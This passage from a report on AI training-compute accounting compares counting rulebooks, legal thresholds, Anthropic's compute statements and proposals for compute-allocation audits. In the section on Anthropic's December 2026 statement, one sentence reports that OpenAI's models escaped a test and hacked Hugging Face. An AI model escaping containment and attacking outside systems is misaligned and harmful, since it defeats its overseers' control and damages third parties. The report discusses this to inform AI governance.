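| Discarded branches | – | – | 1.0 |
| Recomputation | – | – | 2.4 |
| **Total** | **8.0** | **9.5** | **20.9** |

These totals depend on several assumptions:

- The Forum's rules leave out synthetic data. If they include it, the Forum's total is also 9.5.
- The 1.5 for synthetic data covers all the samples, including rejected ones, but not the training of the model that generated them.
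- The developer learned from the discarded branches but didn't merge them into the model or train on their outputs.
- The developer recomputed the whole forward pass once during pre-training, which takes 2 × P × D = 2.4.
- Casper and colleagues' rules include discarded branches, and none of the fine-tuning qualifies for their safety exemption.
- The student doesn't share a base model with its teacher, so nothing counts twice.

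Only the last total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The teacher's 8.0 is also below the threshold, so under the Commission's rules the developer could train both models without either crossing it.

The Commission's total is so close to the threshold that reversing any one of its three exclusions would push it over. Adding the discarded branches gives 10.5, adding recomputation gives 11.9, and adding the teacher gives 17.5. Only the last is clearly above the threshold, given the Commission's 30% margin of error. For this project, at least, whether to count the teacher matters far more than the other two disputes.

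### Exemptions for open resources and safety work

Casper and colleagues exempt open resources, such as published models and datasets, from the total. One reason to do so is that every developer can use an open model, so using one gives nobody a special advantage. Another is that the user may not know how much compute it took to train the model. Casper and colleagues report that the Forum excludes open resources too, but the Forum's brief doesn't mention them.

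The European Commission takes the opposite approach to open models. If a developer starts from existing weights, the compute used to train them counts, even if the weights are published. Suppose a developer takes an open model that required 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for further training. The Commission's total is 11 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while Casper and colleagues' is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's total is the better guide to capability, since the model is equally capable no matter who pre-trained it, but the smaller total is a better measure of the compute this developer used.

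Casper and colleagues include the safety exemption so that accounting rules don't discourage risk mitigation. Without it, a developer just below a threshold might skip safety training to stay under it. The Commission partly avoids this problem by excluding evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But it counts all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, including compute used to train a model to refuse dangerous requests.

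It is difficult to prove that work serves safety alone. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences, can make the model both less harmful and better at following instructions. There is no obvious way to divide the operations in such a run between the two purposes. A separate filter that blocks dangerous answers would be easier to classify as safety work.

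The exemption would also rarely change the outcome. If half of the invented project's fine-tuning were safety training, exempting it would reduce the total from 20.9 to 20.5. The exemption would matter mainly near a threshold, where developers have the strongest incentive to define safety training too broadly. It may be better to count safety training by default but list it separately, so that a regulator can decide whether to subtract it.

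### Itemised reports, separate thresholds and updates

The remaining principles concern how developers report their figures and how governments use them. Casper and colleagues call for separate thresholds for cost and compute, regular updates to the rules, and itemised reports that others can audit.

The case for itemised reports is strong. When a model crosses the EU threshold, the European Commission asks for a FLOP total to two significant figures and a description of the estimation method. A total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ doesn't show how much of the compute went into synthetic data or what the developer left out. With an itemised report, a reader can recalculate the total under any of the three rulebooks, as in the table above.

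Cost and compute need separate thresholds because one can rise while the other falls. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined them. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, the bill covered newly trained models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. As computation gets cheaper, a model could exceed the compute threshold but not be covered because it cost less than $100 million.

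The rules need regular updates because training methods change quickly. Erben and colleagues admit that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. But a definition that changes between the start of training and release can upset a developer's plans, and updates make old and new totals harder to compare. Itemised reports make comparison easier because a regulator can apply the new rules to the old figures.

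Casper and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks: the burden on developers and the risk of leaking sensitive information. The burden is probably modest for a large company with good internal logs, though assigning shared experiments to a particular model would still take some judgement.

Ignoring small items would reduce the burden, but it is risky. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that the United States count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. More recent evidence counts against both cut-offs. According to Epoch AI, training OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% more compute than pre-training GPT-4o, its likely base model. Yet o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions,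 compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Some of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering, but a rule that ignored its extra training would miss an important source of capability.

The risk of leaks is more serious. An itemised report would give competitors valuable information about how much compute a company uses for synthetic data or reinforcement learning. One compromise is to give the full report to a regulator or auditor in confidence and publish only the total, with a statement of what it includes. Outside researchers would then have to rely on the regulator or auditor to check the total.

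### What a usable report should contain

A report that someone else can check and recalculate should have a separate line for each of the following, with zeros where an activity didn't take place:

- **Total:** the FLOP figure, the rulebook and version used, and the date.
- **Pre-training:** active parameters, tokens processed (including repeats), and FLOP.
- **Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning:** FLOP for each stage, including attempts that the model generated but the developer didn't use for training.
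- **Synthetic data:** the model that generated it, the amounts generated and kept, the FLOP used, and whether the data is public.
- **Teachers and reused weights:** each model's name and owner, whether it is open, its training compute if known, and any overlap with compute already counted.
- **Auxiliary models:** FLOP used to train and run reward models and similar tools.
- **Discarded branches and experiments:** FLOP, and whether any data or weights from them went into the final model.
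- **Recomputation:** FLOP, or a statement that the total excludes it.
- **Safety work:** FLOP for any work that the developer wants to exempt, with the reason.
- **Variants:** the released versions that the report covers, and any extra compute for each.
- **Method and evidence:** chip types, GPU-hours, utilisation, number formats, the estimation method, the margin of error, and the logs that support the figures.
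- **Cost:** a separate figure in money, with a list of what it covers.
- **Review:** who checked the report, and which records they saw.

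## How laws and companies use compute figures

Legislators use training compute totals mainly to decide which models and companies need closer attention. Anthropic has begun to publish the share of its compute that goes to each type of work, and some lawmakers want to require such reports.

### Thresholds in law

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The main thresholds now are in the EU, California and New York.

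| Rule | Threshold | What the total covers | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission guidelines | 10²³ FLOP | Compute that directly updates parameters | The model is probably "general-purpose", if it can also generate language, images or video |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Cumulative training compute, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk |
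| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | The model is a "frontier model" |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Training operations | The model is a "frontier model" |

The 10²³ figure is only an indicator. A model that does nothing but transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, however much compute it took.

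When a model's training compute reaches 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or the provider learns that it will, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must supply evidence. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the provider must evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which brings the same duties.

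California's SB 53 bases its requirements on both compute and revenue. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers.

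The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed also covered a model distilled from a frontier model, if its compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has since enacted a similar law, with rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

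The same model can have different compute totals under the European Commission's guidelines and California's SB 53, which has no explicit rule on synthetic data. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate private synthetic training data, the total would be over 10²⁶ under the Commission's guidelines but arguably under 10²⁶ in California. SB 53 also lacks an annex like the Commission's on how to estimate the total.

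### Arguments for and against compute thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They argue that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can estimate it before training begins, and that outsiders can partly verify it. Benchmark scores, by contrast, can't be measured until there is a model to test. The Institute for Law & AI likewise recommends using compute as an initial filter, after which regulators look at the model itself.

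Thresholds also spare small developers, because large amounts of compute are expensive. An H100 chip with a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation, would need about 6.9 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, and 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. Many companies could raise $14 million, but few can spend $140 million on one model.

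Sara Hooker objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, which much smaller models outperformed within a year, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. Falcon had more than twenty times as many parameters, but Llama 3 8B trained on far more tokens, so the gap in compute was smaller. By 6 × P × D, Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10²⁴.

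Another problem is that training totals leave out compute used after training. A model can generate many candidate answers and pick the best, or reason for longer before it answers. Two users of the same model can therefore have quite different capabilities available to them, depending on how much compute they use.

Training compute is also a weak guide to particular harms. A small model trained on protein sequences may add more to the risk of biological weapons than a much larger general chatbot, which is presumably why the 2023 order set a lower threshold for biological models. Hooker suggested adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

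Heim and Koessler accept most of this. They would use compute alone to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not which safeguards a model needs. So the disagreement is largely about how many dangerous models fall below the compute threshold. The regulator may never examine those models, while the developer of a harmless model above the threshold does some unnecessary paperwork.

### Anthropic's December 2026 statement

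On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, he said that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that "in many cases they used considerably less" (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

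This is strong evidence for Hooker's side. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so some leading models of 2026 took no more than about three times as much. McCandlish himself concluded that compute tracks the frontier less well than people expected, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

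*backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), reports a clarification that the figure includes post-training, such as reinforcement learning. Neither the original statement nor the post gives a counting method, a margin of error, or a rule for synthetic data, teacher models and abandoned runs. In the invented project in the previous section, the choice of rulebook changed the total by a factor of 2.6. A Claude model at 9 × 10²⁵ by the narrowest count could therefore be well above 10²⁶ by the broadest.

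It also covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶. Nesov had previously guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ for an earlier family, Opus 4.x. After the announcement, Nesov revised the assumed number format, utilisation and number of tokens per parameter all at once, so it's hard to tell which assumption was wrong.

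Under SB 53, a Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model, so the law would not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would still cover any model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. McCandlish gave no lower bound, so it's unclear how many of the models that "used considerably less" are in that range.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, didn't apply. McCandlish blames its reliance on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That may be only part of the explanation, because SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. For instance, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a lower threshold wouldn't change that.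 Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, later asked the state to strengthen it.

One alternative to compute is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Better algorithms reduce the loss even when compute stays the same, so a limit based on loss would reflect improvements that a FLOP total doesn't. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves. But loss would leave out much of what makes recent models capable, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

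### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic supported SB 53 with its 10²⁶ threshold, which McCandlish describes as a starting point. In June 2026 the company proposed a lower one. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published would cover developers that meet two conditions:

- They develop models that require more than 10²⁵ training FLOP.
- They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

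The framework also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

By October a draft federal bill from Anthropic was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued on 30 November that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models, and that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms.

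McCandlish's statement four days later undercuts the first part of this. If several leading Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold, and a threshold near 10²⁷ would miss them. He added that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, which the company considers reasonable. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between the two thresholds, but he acknowledged that its claim about efficiency is a guess because it can't see its rivals' training data.

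Sacks's point about small firms applies more strongly to a threshold based only on compute. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs around $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the price will fall. Anthropic's second condition is meant to address this. Under the June framework, a startup with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would be exempt, whatever models it trained. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already defended this approach in August, telling Fortune (2026) that the company tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage, often through exemptions based on revenue or training costs.

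However, the financial test would exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply, and better algorithms make that case more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the draft bill as a whole was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

California may rely less on thresholds in the future. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that every AI company would have to follow, along with independent testing throughout training and deployment.

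### Anthropic's compute allocation snapshot

A compute allocation report shows how a company divides its chips among research, safety work, serving customers and other uses, whereas a training total covers only one model. The report is closer to the company-wide records that Jackson and colleagues wanted in 2022.

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of the company's compute use for 13 to 20 July. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

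Both figures are shares of Anthropic's research compute, so they don't show how much compute it uses to serve customers. They probably can't be added together, because one classifies work by its purpose and the other by who did it, so safety research done by an AI agent could count in both. A single week is also a short period, and a large training run starting or finishing that week could have moved the safety share a lot without any change in safety work.

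A low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean little effort. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The same article reports that by August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, based on a sample of about 15,000 tasks that other instances of Claude assessed. Because the 26% is based on tasks rather than compute, it measures something different from the 12% figure, which also has a different date.

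Outsiders can't yet check any of these numbers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises that independent evaluators working inside the company will monitor such metrics, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

### Dean and Larsen's reporting scheme

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen (2026) propose turning snapshots like this into regular, audited reports to verify a slowdown in which companies move chips from improving AI to other uses. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers.

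The company first logs every workload in GPU-hours, with the type of chip, the time, the user or owner, and the code or data involved. For work with a finished model, it also records the model and, where it can, the input and output text. Some customers' contracts forbid keeping that text, which makes their usage harder to classify.

Next, it converts all its chips to one unit, such as the equivalent of an H100. The conversion ratio affects how much of the compute is attributed to training. Suppose a new chip does arithmetic four times as fast as an H100 but reads memory only twice as fast. A company trains on the new chip for 100 hours and serves customers on an H100 for 100 hours. Training took 80% of the compute if each new-chip hour counts as four H100 hours, but 67% if it counts as two. Dean and Larsen would require companies to publish their ratios.

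The company then sorts the workloads into categories, using both AI and human reviewers, and estimates how many chips were idle. In one of the examples, the result is:

| Category | Share of all compute |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer usage that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Idle chips | 7% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
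| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% |

The 4% in the last row is about 6% of research compute, the same as Anthropic's safety share. If the company adds the misuse classifiers, it can report 8% of all compute. The 4%, 6% and 8% all describe the same allocation, so a percentage means little without its denominator and a list of what it includes.

The company would publish the results perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its likely errors and short descriptions of, say, 30 non-capabilities projects picked at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute labelled non-capabilities were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If 2% were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 45%. To catch the error, readers would also have to recognise it from the company's own description.

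Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. This kind of accounting has an advantage over a training total because it must assign every GPU-hour to a category. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks, and an auditor can check whether the categories add up to that. Nobody has to decide whether abandoned runs count, because they used chips like everything else. The auditor still needs a complete list of the company's chips, including any it rents.

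### Classification and misreporting

The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen include anything that makes AI more capable to any degree, even if it also improves safety, and admit that they can't define it precisely. This rule would usually put mixed work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, under capabilities. If such work took 5% of research compute, a company that classified it as safety could report a safety share of 11% rather than 6% without changing what it does.

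A broad definition of capabilities makes it harder to inflate the safety share. Under a cap, however, it would also count useful safety research against a company if that research had some side benefit for capabilities. Dean and Larsen think the exact boundary matters less than whether a company can use "non-capabilities" compute to make large capability gains. That is a sensible test for verifying a slowdown, but it is less helpful for comparing safety efforts across companies, which requires every company to draw the boundary in the same place.

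Executives could also lie, or staff could mislead them. Perhaps more often, a company under pressure to meet a target would classify doubtful cases in its own favour, or leave out work done on other companies' chips, without anyone lying outright. Dean and Larsen want the reports to make explicit claims about these weak points and to carry legal liability, for example as part of a company's financial disclosures. They expect this to prompt more internal checking, since chief executives and boards would want to be sure the reports were accurate.

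They concede that their basic scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error is small next to a cut from 66% to 20%, but larger than the 4% for non-capabilities research in their example. The reports could then show that a company had slowed down and still be nearly useless for tracking its safety research.

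In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. On 7 December, State Senator Josh Becker introduced a California bill that would require monthly, independently verified reports on how much compute leading developers devote to safety and to capabilities. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would also cap the share of compute that a company can use for AI systems that build more capable successors, and a state agency would review the cap every quarter.

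A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research still lets the amount grow if the company adds chips. A company that uses 66% of its 100,000 chips for this research uses 66,000. If it grows to 400,000 chips under a 20% cap, it can use 80,000. Regulators would need the total as well as the percentages to know whether the research had slowed down.
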